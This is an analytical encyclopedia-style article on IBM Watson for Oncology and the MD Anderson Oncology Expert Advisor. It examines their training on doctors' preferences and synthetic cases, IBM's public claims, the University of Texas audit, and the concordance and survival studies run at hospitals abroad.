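# IBM Watson for Oncology and its unsafe cancer treatment recommendations

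## How Watson for Oncology was built and trained, 2011 to 2017

Watson for Oncology was a computer program that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a hospital in New York, trained it, and IBM sold it to hospitals from about 2014. It became notorious in July 2018, when the health news site STAT published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). The article reported on internal slides in which an IBM doctor put much of the blame for bad recommendations on the program's training by MSK doctors.

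Products of this kind are called clinical decision support software, which advises clinicians but leaves the decision to them. The quality of the advice depends on its source, and IBM's public account of that source differed from what its staff and MSK later described.

### From a quiz show to a cancer hospital

In 2011, an earlier IBM machine called Watson beat two champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, on the American television quiz show Jeopardy!, in which players must identify what a clue refers to. Watson broke each clue into keywords and phrases, searched about 200 million pages of stored text for related passages, and ran hundreds of language-analysis programs in parallel to score possible answers. An answer scored higher if many programs reached it independently, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if its best score was high enough.

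This works when somebody has already written down the right answer, but for a cancer patient, often nobody has. Two good oncologists can disagree about the same case, especially once a first treatment has failed and there are few trials to go on. *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, in IEEE Spectrum, reported that no article or guideline yet held the answer for some decisions that MSK's lung cancer specialists made, and that the way to find it was to watch the doctors practise. Mike Barborak, a Watson engineer, told the magazine that asking what is wrong with a patient, given hundreds of pages of medical record, "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer." IBM had to adapt the technology for medicine, and then again for each specialty.

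In March 2012, Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) announced an agreement with IBM to develop a cancer tool. IBM would supply computing power and software for processing ordinary written language, and the hospital would supply clinical knowledge, molecular and genomic data and its large store of case histories. They promised an "outcome and evidence-based" system, meaning that it would draw on patient outcomes as well as published research. They planned to start with lung, breast and prostate cancer, pilot the tool in late 2012 and distribute it more widely a year later. Mark Kris, the lung cancer specialist who helped lead the work at MSK, said the tool was needed because 85% of cancer patients are treated outside specialist centers, and new findings can take years to reach their doctors.

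Training began with the records of real patients. In early 2013, Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) was using its own past records, stripped of identifying details, to teach the system which facts to consider, including blood tests, the size and position of the tumor, genetic mutations and whether the cancer had spread, according to The ASCO Post's *IBM's Watson Goes Through Basic Training in Oncology*. MSK's joint announcement with IBM and the insurer WellPoint, *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, put the starting set at 1,500 lung cancer cases. At that stage the system covered only drug treatment, not surgery or radiation.

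### One patient's path through the system

In 2016, the electronic record of a woman with breast cancer at Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore, India, had a button marked "Ask Watson". The software analyzed more than 100 patient attributes, according to MDedge's *It's elementary*. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) described a later version whose breast cancer module had 270 attributes, including family history, other illnesses, how active the patient still was, genetic results, earlier treatments and how well the major organs worked.

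The health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, examined a paper from Manipal in which the hospital's team described how the attributes were taken from the record. According to its methods section, two senior oncology fellows read the cases, picked out the relevant facts and typed them in. Coiera gathered from the online appendix that the software received a list of values, one for each feature. Coiera suspected that people had done the hard part, finding and interpreting the information, and that the software had done the easier job of sorting. IBM maintained that the software could extract and summarize a good deal of text from records, provided a clinician checked the result.

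At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patient data. Data entry was easier for Dutch researchers, who tested Watson on a narrower question, whether to give chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) reports that they had to enter at least 13 items per patient. The first case took them ten minutes, but after twenty cases they needed only about a minute and a half for each, and Watson returned its answer in seconds.

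It came as a list of treatments in three colors. Doctors in China who ran 250 colorectal cases through the system defined the labels in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*:

- Green, "recommended": strong evidence supports the treatment.
- Orange, "for consideration": a potentially suitable alternative, which the oncologist should weigh. (Some hospitals' accounts call this color amber or yellow.)
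- Red, "not recommended": the patient has a condition that rules the treatment out, or there is strong evidence against it.

The software gave doses and side effects for drug options, and attached published studies to each option for doctors to read. It returned nothing for patients it did not cover. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations* reports that in lung cancer these included patients with a single isolated metastasis.

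In a September 2017 story, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, STAT reported that the color-coded ranking came entirely from the training by MSK's doctors, not from those studies. The doctors decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment should follow from them. The software then searched the literature, some of which MSK had selected, for papers to set beside the recommendation. The ranking reproduced the doctors' preferences and did not depend on whether earlier patients had lived or died.

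IBM gave a different account that summer. A caption to its illustration in The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* described the software as ranking treatments by level of supporting evidence. STAT's account looks better founded, partly because it fits a paper with IBM co-authors. In that paper, Suwanvecho and colleagues call the training cases the system's source of "ground truth". They describe the journals as part of a separate collection that the software can search for evidence matching a case, along with the widely used American treatment guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN).

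Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, found that the software recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally gave taxanes only when it had. The study attached to the recommendation showed that taxanes work in patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and Kang could not find out why the software recommended one for patients without such spread. A doctor at MSK may have had a sound reason, but the software did not show it, although the 2012 announcement had promised users a detailed record of how the system arrived at its advice. Keikes and colleagues called the product a "black box" because users could see what went in and what came out but had to guess how the system got from one to the other.

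### A few doctors and some invented patients

In 2017, STAT's reporters sat in on one training session for bladder cancer on Manhattan's Upper East Side. Five IBM engineers sat across a table from three MSK oncologists: a surgeon, a radiation specialist and a specialist in drug treatment. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, ran the meeting.

A few minutes in, the doctors had to decide what the software should recommend when a cancer has survived six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, but the surgeon, Tim Donahue, said that this seldom cures such patients and that he had not seen it lengthen their lives. Another was more chemotherapy, with radiation. "We don't have a randomized trial to support every decision," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, who did not see how they could know what to color green without evidence. They had to choose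 colors anyway. They then worked through more scenarios, some with a large body of research behind them but many without.

After such meetings, the team repeatedly compared the software's treatment scores with the doctors'. Seidman described the process at a breast cancer symposium, as Chief Healthcare Executive reported in *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation*. The software and the doctors each scored the possible treatments for a case as green, yellow or red. Most disagreements were between yellow and green; the team dreaded those between red and green. The doctors usually judged that they had been right, but occasionally decided that the software had the better answer. Seidman estimated that each case took a physician five to seven minutes.

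Watson was trained on few cases. Andrew Norden, the IBM deputy chief health officer who presented the slides, gave totals for eight cancers as of July 2017, ranging from 635 cases for lung cancer down to 106 for ovarian. At Seidman's pace, 106 cases would take a doctor nine to twelve hours, not counting the time needed to compose them. One or two doctors did the training for each type of cancer. Norden complained that the team had settled on the number of cases "without statistical input." For comparison, Keikes and colleagues wrote 190 test patients just to cover the branches of one decision, chemotherapy after colon surgery. Testing every branch differs from training, but 106 cases for all of ovarian cancer must have left many combinations of attributes with no close match.

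Seidman answered the worry about numbers by comparing the training to an apprenticeship. He told CancerNetwork, in *IBM Watson Collaboration Aims to Improve Oncology Decision Support Tools*, that a cancer specialist sees only 200 to 400 new patients while training in a subspecialty. The comparison makes the software seem better trained than it was, because a trainee already has a medical education and also finds out how the patients fare.

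By 2017, Watson for Oncology was trained on synthetic cases, which MSK's doctors had invented with IBM's engineers to show the system a range of clinical situations. MSK confirmed this to STAT and defended it. The hospital said that historical cases were used at first, and that the system was still in development in 2014. IBM then concluded that synthetic cases, which the team designed to represent groups of actual MSK patients, were better suited to training. MSK said that standards of care change quickly, so an old record may show a treatment that no good doctor would now choose. It added that a record shows only the treatment the patient received, while a synthetic case can include several acceptable ones.

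Both reasons are fair, and some of the outside experts STAT consulted agreed that hypothetical patients could train such a system well if they resembled real ones. Jonathan Chen of Stanford wanted someone to check that they did. Jana Eggers, who ran the AI company Nara Logics, asked why anyone would make up personas "when you have the real people". Invented patients also have no outcomes, a drawback that MSK's statement did not address. The software could learn only a doctor's opinion of what to do from these cases, so they could not provide the "outcome" half of what IBM and MSK had promised in 2012.

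Real records had probably disappeared from the process, but this is not certain. STAT reported in 2017 that later bladder cancer sessions would use data on real MSK patients. The slides and MSK's own statement, which came out the next year, are more direct evidence and point to synthetic cases.

MSK's doctors openly acknowledged that the system carried their opinions. Seidman told STAT that the hospital was not hesitant about "inserting our bias", which he called "a very unapologetic bias", because long experience was the next best thing to a randomized trial. He said the trainers followed the evidence where it existed, and that without it, a doctor who rarely saw a given cancer was better off with MSK's view than with none. Nigam Shah, who teaches medicine and data science at Stanford, told STAT that buyers believed they had the consensus of the whole hospital when they had that of a small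 subset of it. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, also objected to the choice of hospital. MSK's patients are mostly well off, and she expected the software to pick up biases of race, gender and class from the way doctors treat them. Doctors abroad also complained about American habits of treatment.

Training by hand also made the system slow to change. "It's been a struggle to update, I'll be honest," Kris told STAT. He said one conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. A doctor could act on that the next morning, but the team first had to add the new literature to the software and then new cases, because the cases determined the ranking. MSK had justified inventing patients by citing the speed of medical progress, but the method made it hard to keep the system up to date with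 that progress.

IBM was more upbeat about the pace. John Kelly, the senior vice president in charge of Watson, told The ASCO Post in June 2017 that training Watson on a new cancer now took about 30 days, down from six to nine months. But the bladder cancer work that STAT observed was expected to take months. Users in China understood that MSK's team updated the database every month or two. That may well be true, though regular updates would not necessarily include the latest findings.

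### What IBM told the public

Some of the early publicity was accurate when it appeared. MSK was using historical records in 2013, but that year's announcement went much further, claiming that Watson could sift through 1.5 million patient records, including outcomes, in seconds.

The later statements are harder to excuse. In a December 2016 IBM blog post, *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, the company's deputy chief health officer praised the product's "evidence-based recommendations". Seven months later, IBM's deputy chief health officer told the company's managers that the recommendations rested on the views of a few specialists. On a product page dated February 2017, IBM said the software compared each patient with "thousands of historical cases". Norden's counts imply a total of between 1,400 and 4,600 cases across the eight cancers, so "thousands" may have been right, but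 "historical" was wrong by MSK's own account. In the spring of 2018, Kelly told an audience that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results."

In 2017, STAT asked Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, whether relying on one hospital skewed the advice. She replied, "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. The claim was false for Watson for Oncology, because the millions of articles she had in mind were not used to rank treatments.

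Some American customers misunderstood the software. The head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter said he and his colleagues described it to patients as "a worldwide consultation". Robert Garrett, chief executive of the New Jersey hospital group Hackensack Meridian Health, believed its database recorded which treatments doctors around the world had given for colon cancer and which had worked best.

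## The MD Anderson project and the University of Texas audit, 2012 to 2017

While MSK's doctors were training Watson for Oncology, IBM was working with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston on a different system, the Oncology Expert Advisor (OEA). The two are easy to confuse because both used IBM's Watson technology to suggest cancer treatments and both were developed with famous cancer hospitals. But IBM sold Watson for Oncology around the world, while the OEA stayed at MD Anderson and never went into clinical use there. IBM told STAT that the two efforts were separate.

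So the OEA's collapse is more relevant to IBM's claim that Watson in general could read patients' records and learn from them. It is not evidence that Watson for Oncology gave bad advice.

### From one blood disorder to lung cancer

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. According to CIO, a trade magazine, the software was meant to take in medical literature, research data and patient records, and help community oncologists give the same care as MD Anderson's doctors. Lynda Chin, who chaired the hospital's genomic medicine department, led the project.

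MD Anderson (2013) first announced the project publicly on October 18, 2013, saying that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". The OEA would start with leukemia. It would suggest treatments, help doctors notice adverse events and automatically match patients to clinical trials. Chin stressed the trials because "what we know today will not be enough for many patients".

Courtney DiNardo, an MD Anderson doctor, demonstrated a prototype at that day's news conference. The Texas Tribune reported that the team had loaded it with 25,000 leukemia cases and that it produced recommendations for individual patients. DiNardo told the audience that clinicians still made the final decision. SiliconANGLE (2013) described a display of several possible treatments, each with a rating and the research behind it, plus any suitable trials at the hospital. A month later, MD Anderson's *The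 future of cancer treatment and research* (2013) said that the hospital's doctors would "soon" use the system and that the hospital hoped to bring it to all its clinics.

The project first targeted myelodysplastic syndrome, in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells, and only the lower-risk form, according to the commentator Thomas Dinsmore in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*. This was much narrower than the publicity implied. MD Anderson treated about 300 cases a year. The project added five more types of leukemia after eight months, according to CIO, or after about eighteen months, according to Dinsmore, who quotes the team's request to the university's Board of Regents. The dates may differ because the team and IBM agreed on the change before the board considered it. Lung cancer followed about two years after the leukemias. Rob Merkel, who ran oncology at Watson Health, told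 the Wall Street Journal that the focus moved because the project was in an "evaluation phase".

MD Anderson and IBM also expected to make money. Dinsmore quotes a contract clause under which the hospital would pay IBM about a third of the value it got from Watson, and at least $450,000 a month, if the pilot became fully operational.

### Reading the records and finding enough patients

A Washington Post reporter visited the leukemia department in 2015 for a story that the Daily Herald ran as *IBM Watson's next feat?* Staff from MD Anderson and IBM had spent months loading the software with medications, lab tests, imaging results and visit notes for thousands of patients. It had trouble telling whether "cold" in a doctor's note meant an infection or a temperature, and whether "T2" meant a kind of MRI scan or a stage of cancer, and a person had to check every record.

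The early recommendations were poor too. "You would put in a diagnosis, and he would return a random treatment," said Tapan Kadia, a leukemia specialist. The doctors responded by entering the treatments they thought right, with their reasons, and by choosing key journal articles for the system to draw on. The OEA therefore depended on doctors supplying the answers, much as Watson for Oncology did, although the announcement had promised that it would find insights in data.

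The system improved, and by 2015 the department's trainees were using it to summarize patients' histories. Koichi Takahashi, a recent trainee, said it did this better than he could. Kadia said it occasionally suggested an option he wished he had thought of. The reporter watched Kadia consult it about a 23-year-old woman whose leukemia seemed to have returned. It listed standard treatments and trials, with high or medium confidence. Kadia preferred a new trial he had recently discussed with a colleague.

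In a 2017 STAT investigation that Scientific American republished, Chin said that getting a machine to read medical records, with their acronyms, errors and personal shorthand, was "a lot harder than anyone thought". She also said that nobody had an established way to test the safety of a digital treatment adviser, show that it complied with regulations or fit it into a working day on the ward.

Chin called the last obstacle, too few patients, a showstopper. The team wanted to find groups of patients who responded to a treatment or had a particular side effect, and a single hospital could not supply enough cases. "You may have 10,000 patients for lung cancer," Chin said, and that was still not many. Ten yes-or-no facts about each patient would divide 10,000 people into 1,024 groups of about ten, and the patients within each group would have had different treatments. Watson had no network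 of other hospitals to supply more cases.

Dinsmore rejects these explanations. He argues that the team knew from the start that it had only one hospital's data, and that it would hardly have asked to add five leukemias if messy records had been an insurmountable problem. The first point is a good argument against the decision to begin, but it doesn't show that Chin was wrong about why the work stalled. The second is weaker, since teams do expand projects that are in trouble. Dinsmore also says that the team faced the safety questions only in theory, because the OEA never got past the prototype stage. But doctors were already consulting it about real patients in 2015, so the questions were practical by then.

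### How the project stopped

The plan to try the OEA at other hospitals was never carried out. Chin told the university's auditors that potential partners showed "a lack of engagement or interest" and that compliance and security reviews of the cloud database took too long. Dinsmore finds these reasons contradictory, because a hospital with no interest would never reach a security review, but they could be true of different hospitals. He guesses that outside hospitals refused to upload patients' records to IBM's cloud, but offers no evidence.

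In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its electronic records system, ClinicStation, with a commercial one called Epic. The team had built the OEA to work with ClinicStation, and nobody adapted it to Epic, so the OEA could no longer take in current patient data and some of its existing data went out of date. On September 1, 2016, IBM ended support for the pilot and demonstration systems.

Press reports, including STAT's, often date the break to February 2017, when the story came out. The hospital called it a "hold". Its president, Ronald DePinho, told staff that the pause would allow a "more mature commercialization plan". The university invited bids for similar work and allowed previous partners to apply. IBM declined to tell the Wall Street Journal whether it had bid. As late as June 2017, IBM told BioWorld that its relationship with MD Anderson was continuing.

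### The audit and its limits

The University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, audited the project in the autumn of 2016 and published its report on January 31, 2017. The hospital had spent $62.1 million on the project, and the auditors found that it had skirted the System's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures*.

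Accounts differ on how much each company received. CIO reports almost $40 million for IBM and over $21 million for the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which wrote a business plan and worked on linking the system to the hospital's databases. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* lists $2.4 million for IBM's first contract, $39 million for its renewals, and $23 million for PwC. These add up to $64.4 million, which is more than the total, so CIO's figures are probably closer to what the hospital paid.

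The hospital and IBM extended their contract 12 times. The auditors reviewed six purchases, worth a total of $51.4 million, in which the hospital had chosen a supplier without competing bids. This is allowed if the buyer justifies it. CIO's summary covers four of the six purchases. Two lacked the formal justification and approval, someone without authority had signed the third, and the fourth was in order.

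Payments to IBM stayed just below the level that needed board approval, according to Engadget (2017), and the project spent donations that had not yet arrived. Jho Low, an investor, had pledged $50 million to the work. CIO reported that almost all the spending went ahead without the board's approval. This may be an overstatement, since Dinsmore says that the team asked the regents for $14 million to add the five leukemias, and that in February 2014 the regents approved the plan for outside pilots.

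The most serious finding was that the hospital paid invoices whether or not the contractor had delivered the agreed work. The auditors held Chin responsible for this, for signing contracts without authority and for not following the hospital's IT policies. She had left MD Anderson in April 2015 for a post at the University of Texas System, and she responded in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She said that signing one change order had been "genuinely a mistake", which the hospital soon corrected. She rejected the other criticisms, arguing that the OEA was a research experiment and should not have been judged by the rules for IT projects, and that the hospital's senior IT managers had attended the weekly meetings. On the invoices, she said that "the deliverables were met", although they weren't identical to what a contract had specified 18 months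 earlier.

William McRaven, the university's chancellor, partly agreed with Chin. He accepted the auditors' finding about payments but wrote that goals naturally shift in research and that this can make the original contract terms moot. He added that the incomplete records made it "impossible to determine whether or not the revised milestones were met". Chin's claim remains unproved because the project she led had not kept the documents that would settle it.

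Chin is married to DePinho, which made the matter more awkward for the hospital. DePinho resigned soon after the audit came out, and CIO, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributed his resignation to the fallout. His strained relations with the faculty, which the Texas Tribune had reported in 2013, may also have contributed.

The auditors looked only at contracting, purchasing and compliance, though many readers took the audit as a verdict on Watson. The auditors wrote that their report was not "an opinion on the scientific basis or functional capabilities of the system", which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. The audit's best-known phrase, that the OEA was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use", described what IBM and the university had agreed, not a test result. The auditors reported it along with a ban on using the system to treat patients.

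### What the 90% figure measured

IBM replied in a statement to Forbes, quoted by Best Practice AI, that the OEA's recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time, that the project "was a success", and that MD Anderson could probably have deployed it. The last claim is hard to reconcile with IBM's own agreement that the system was not ready for patients.

The 90% figure applied only to lung cancer and has little support. Becker's traces it to staff interviews in the audit, and the auditors were not assessing the technology. IBM told BioWorld that it was working with MD Anderson to publish the pilot's results.

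The hospital's team did publish an evaluation, in The Oncologist. Simon and colleagues, in *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care* (2019), tested the OEA on past records, using about 1,000 patients for whom they had established the correct answers. They measured how much of the correct material the system found (recall) and how much of what it returned was correct (precision). For reading records they reported an F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is high only if both are high. The results varied a great deal by task:

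- Extracting facts that do not depend on time, such as the diagnosis: F1 of 90% to 96%.
- Extracting facts that do, such as the order of a patient's past treatments: F1 of 63% to 65%.
- Listing approved treatments for the patient: recall of 99.9%, precision of 88%.
- Finding clinical trials the patient could join: recall of 97.9%, precision of 96.9%.

The 90% to 96% figure, which is easily mistaken for IBM's, measures the system's reading rather than its advice. The 88% figure is closer to what IBM was describing. *Research and Application of Artificial Intelligence Based on Electronic Health Records*, a later review, confirms that it applied to lung cancer, and BioWorld had put the OEA's accuracy at "almost 90 percent" in 2017. It is unclear whether IBM's claim rested on this number. If it did, "agreeing with experts" was a generous description, because the number measures whether the OEA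 listed the right treatments, and a doctor still has to choose among them. The OEA almost never left out an approved treatment that belonged on the list, but about one in eight of the treatments it listed did not belong there.

The weak result matters because an oncologist choosing the next drug needs to know which ones the patient has already had, in what order, and when the cancer came back. With an F1 of about 64%, and precision and recall roughly equal, the system would miss about a third of such facts, and about a third of those it reported would be wrong. This fits Chin's complaint about records much better than what she told Xconomy, that the OEA was "a success technically" and could do what the team had designed it to do. Simon and colleagues concluded only that they had shown technical feasibility. All their data came from past patients, so they could not show whether the OEA would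 have improved anyone's treatment.

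## Hospitals abroad and the studies of agreement with doctors, 2015 to 2026

Watson for Oncology sold mostly outside the United States. In December 2016, IBM counted more than 30 hospitals and health systems that used it. In September 2017, STAT reported that more than 50 hospitals on five continents used it, only two of them American. By July 2018, IBM's count had reached 230. These figures include both hospitals that relied on the advice and hospitals that gave it a minor role, so they do not measure how much hospitals used it.

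Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, said the price was $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products a hospital bought. Some hospitals also paid for consulting, and linking the software to their medical records was expensive.

### How hospitals used it

Manipal Hospitals in India wanted to save its specialists' time. Its tumor board of about 20 doctors typically studied a case for a week and discussed it for an hour. S.P. Somashekhar, a Manipal cancer surgeon, told STAT that for every case the board discussed, there were five it could not get to.

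At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat in a "Watson center" with five doctors and saw the recommendations on a large screen. Uhn Lee, who ran the program, said junior doctors could now point to the survival figures when a senior colleague insisted on a different treatment. Patients also received a packet with their options and the relevant articles, which they could use to question the doctors' choice.

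Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok adapted the software to its own practice, which follows Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. Nan Chen, who managed the program, said the doctors saw little point in this because the software then recommended the treatments they had just trained it to recommend.

Chen was more enthusiastic about UB Songdo, a hospital his company controlled in the capital of Mongolia. It had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed the software's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. "That is the kind of thing that IBM is dreaming about," Chen said. Patients there would otherwise have seen generalists with little or no cancer training, so the software may have helped them more than anyone. But these doctors were the least able to recognize a bad suggestion. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*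 (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of the software, none of them from Mongolia.

Many of the complaints were that the software favored American practice. Leif Jensen, who directed the cancer center at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, said the software put too much stress on American studies and too little on large international ones. Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center liked having survival data at hand. Taiwan uses the same guidelines as the United States, but his patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects. In South Korea, researchers reported at a 2017 conference that national insurance did not cover the treatment the software most often recommended for breast cancer. IBM replied that hospitals could customize the system for local practice, drug availability and cost.

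### What counts as agreement

Most published research on the software compared its advice with what doctors had chosen for the same patients. The usual measure is concordance:

concordance = (cases where the doctors' choice was "recommended" + cases where it was "for consideration") ÷ all cases

This rule is generous. If the software's first choice is drug A, and it lists B, C and D as alternatives, a doctor who prescribes D counts as agreeing with it. Coiera pointed out that a longer list makes a match more likely, and that the best-known study did not report how long the lists were. He suggested reporting where the doctors' choice appeared on the list.

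High concordance doesn't show that the advice is good, since the doctors and the software may make the same mistake. Low concordance is also hard to interpret, because a preference for a different but equally effective drug counts the same as a choice that could endanger the patient. Because the software reproduced the preferences of MSK's doctors, concordance mostly measures how closely other doctors' habits resemble theirs, not whether patients live longer.

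IBM gave favourable explanations for both high and low rates of agreement between Watson and doctors. At a 2017 cancer conference, researchers reported that Watson agreed with doctors at Manipal in 96.4% of lung cancer cases, 92.7% of rectal cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases. According to Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*, these rates were in line with what IBM expected, since perfect agreement would leave little reason to buy the software. Agreement was 49% for 185 South Korean patients with stomach cancer, which IBM's Andrew Norden attributed to different guidelines.

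### How 73% became 93% at Manipal

The best-known result comes from Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*. In 2016 they ran 638 breast cancer cases through the software, all of which had received treatment recommendations from Manipal's tumor board between 2014 and 2016. The software placed the board's original choice in one of its two accepted categories in 73% of cases, but in the "recommended" category in only 46%.

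Some of the board's decisions were two years old by then, and treatment had changed. So the board reviewed only the cases where it had disagreed with the software, without seeing the software's answer, according to the paper's abstract. Agreement rose to 93%, including 62% in the "recommended" category.

Because the board reviewed only the disagreements again, the rate of agreement could only rise. At first about 466 of the 638 cases agreed and 172 did not. The 466 stayed in the count as agreements, so the final figure had to be between 73% and 100%. To reach 93%, or about 593 cases, the board must have switched about 127 of the 172 to treatments that counted as agreement. If it had also reviewed the other 466 and switched one in ten to a treatment that did not count, 47 agreements would have been lost and the figure would have been about 86%. The real loss may have been smaller, since the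 board's choices were mostly moving toward the software's recommendations, but the study could not detect it. Coiera therefore trusted only the 73% figure.

IBM presented the rise in agreement, which it then put at 73% to 90%, as evidence that Watson had kept up with the science. The claim has some merit, because the board did come to agree with many of the software's answers. IBM's post also gave a figure of 45% for metastatic cancer, which almost certainly came from the first comparison, though the post did not say so. The Hospitalist reported initial agreement of 79% for the 514 patients whose cancer had not spread. Combined with 45% for the other 124, this gives about 72% overall, close to IBM's starting figure of 73%.

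According to the post, "Watson wasn't wrong" in the metastatic cases, because doctors had often overridden sound advice to suit a patient's circumstances. But Norden told Fierce Biotech that the study was not designed to show whether Watson or the doctors were right.

### Disagreements over drugs and insurance

Two studies from Gil show how much depends on the "for consideration" category. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, compared the software with the hospital's tumor board for 69 patients who were candidates for chemotherapy. The board's choice was "recommended" in 46.4% of cases, and in one of the two categories in 87.0%. (The paper's conclusion gives 88.4%, which is its figure for the software's agreement with the NCCN guidelines.)

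The board followed those guidelines in 97.1% of cases. Watson's recommendations and the board's choices mostly fell within the same guidelines, but their first choices matched less than half the time because the guidelines allow several drug combinations. Many of these disagreements were probably harmless.

The software was not always at fault when it disagreed with doctors. For some stage II colon cancers with a genetic feature called high microsatellite instability, it advised monitoring without chemotherapy. Kim and colleagues write that most clinicians might still give chemotherapy if the patient had other risk factors, although several studies had found no benefit from the standard drug in such patients. In a concordance study, this disagreement counts against the software.

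Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, studied 65 Gil patients with advanced stomach cancer. Watson rated the hospital's treatment "recommended" for 27 of them (41.5%) and either "recommended" or "for consideration" for 57 (87.7%). The researchers listed a reason for each of the 38 cases in which the treatment was not rated "recommended". In 19, the doctors gave only S-1, a chemotherapy drug used routinely in Korea but not in the United States. Another 11 involved different drug combinations for metastatic HER2-positive cancers. Three patients wanted to join a trial, three refused a drug that insurance did not cover, and in two cases the software had not accounted for a complicated medical history.

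Choi and colleagues say that the software did not recognize S-1, but their numbers suggest that it did. Only eight patients fell outside both categories, so it must have accepted S-1 for at least 11 of the 19. It is also unclear whether the doctors decided before they saw the software's advice. Choi and colleagues write in one passage that the doctors had already made their recommendations, and in another that the doctors made the final decision with reference to the software's. If the doctors had seen the advice first, they would have been more likely to agree with it.

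A larger South Korean study, of 656 patients with colorectal cancer, found lower agreement, at 48.9% for "recommended" and 65.8% for both categories combined. In metastatic disease, agreement fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after Korean insurance began to pay for biologic drugs, according to Wu and colleagues. Doctors adopted the new drugs, while the software continued to recommend older chemotherapy.

Doctors at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tested the software on only 31 invented patients and agreed with its advice in about 33% of cases. The hospital decided not to buy it, and the doctors never published the result. One of them said the advice was acceptable in another third of cases, though not quite what they would have chosen, and seriously flawed in the remaining third. Under Manipal's rule, some of the acceptable third might have counted as agreement, which would have brought the Danish rate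 much closer to South Korea's. The more important finding is the seriously flawed third, which a concordance rate would not have distinguished from the acceptable advice that doctors simply wouldn't have chosen.

### When a panel judged both sides

Bumrungrad's doctors used a better design. Suwanvecho and colleagues took treatments that doctors had given in 2017 and 2018 without seeing the software's advice, and paired each with a green (recommended) option from the software that was available in Thailand. In 166 of the 313 pairs, the two treatments were identical. For the other 147, a panel of the hospital's experienced oncologists judged both treatments without knowing which came from the software.

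The panel found both options acceptable in 53 of these pairs. When it preferred one of two acceptable options, it chose the software's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times. In the remaining 94 pairs it rejected at least one:

- only the software's option: 47 pairs
- only the doctors' option: 19 pairs
- both options: 28 pairs

The panel rejected the software's advice in 75 of the 313 pairs (24%) and the doctors' treatment in 47 (15%). The gap was widest in lung cancer, where the panel rejected only the software's option 19 times and only the doctors' four times. It judged the software's chemotherapy too toxic for one 75-year-old lung cancer patient. But it also rejected the doctors' decision to give another only palliative radiation, when the software had advised chemotherapy.

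The panel called a treatment "unacceptable" if it was contrary to Bumrungrad's practice, so a rejected option was not necessarily unsafe, and the standard favored the hospital's doctors. The panel also met in 2019, when some of the doctors' and the software's treatments were out of date. The study, which IBM paid for, is still the most informative of the agreement studies because it shows that the doctors were sometimes wrong and that the software was wrong more often.

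### Survival and changed decisions

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied whether 235 patients with stomach cancer at a hospital in Qingdao, China, lived longer when their treatment matched the software's advice. The software rated the hospital's treatment "recommended" in 43.0% of cases and either "recommended" or "for consideration" in 54.5%. The study left out another 63 patients whom the software did not cover. Counting them as disagreements would lower the 54.5% to 43%.

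Patients whose treatment matched Watson's recommendations survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 for the rest. The abstract reports a hazard ratio of 0.312, meaning that at any given time their risk of death was about 31% of the other group's. It describes this figure as adjusted for other factors, but the paper's table lists it as unadjusted. The adjusted figure is 0.374, which is still a large difference.

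The software's advice is unlikely to explain the difference in survival, because the doctors chose every treatment themselves and the researchers ran the software afterwards. Patients in the unmatched group more often had stage IV cancer (37% against 29%), and among stage IV patients alone the difference in survival was not statistically significant. The researchers adjusted for stage, but they could not account for everything that leads a doctor to depart from standard treatment.

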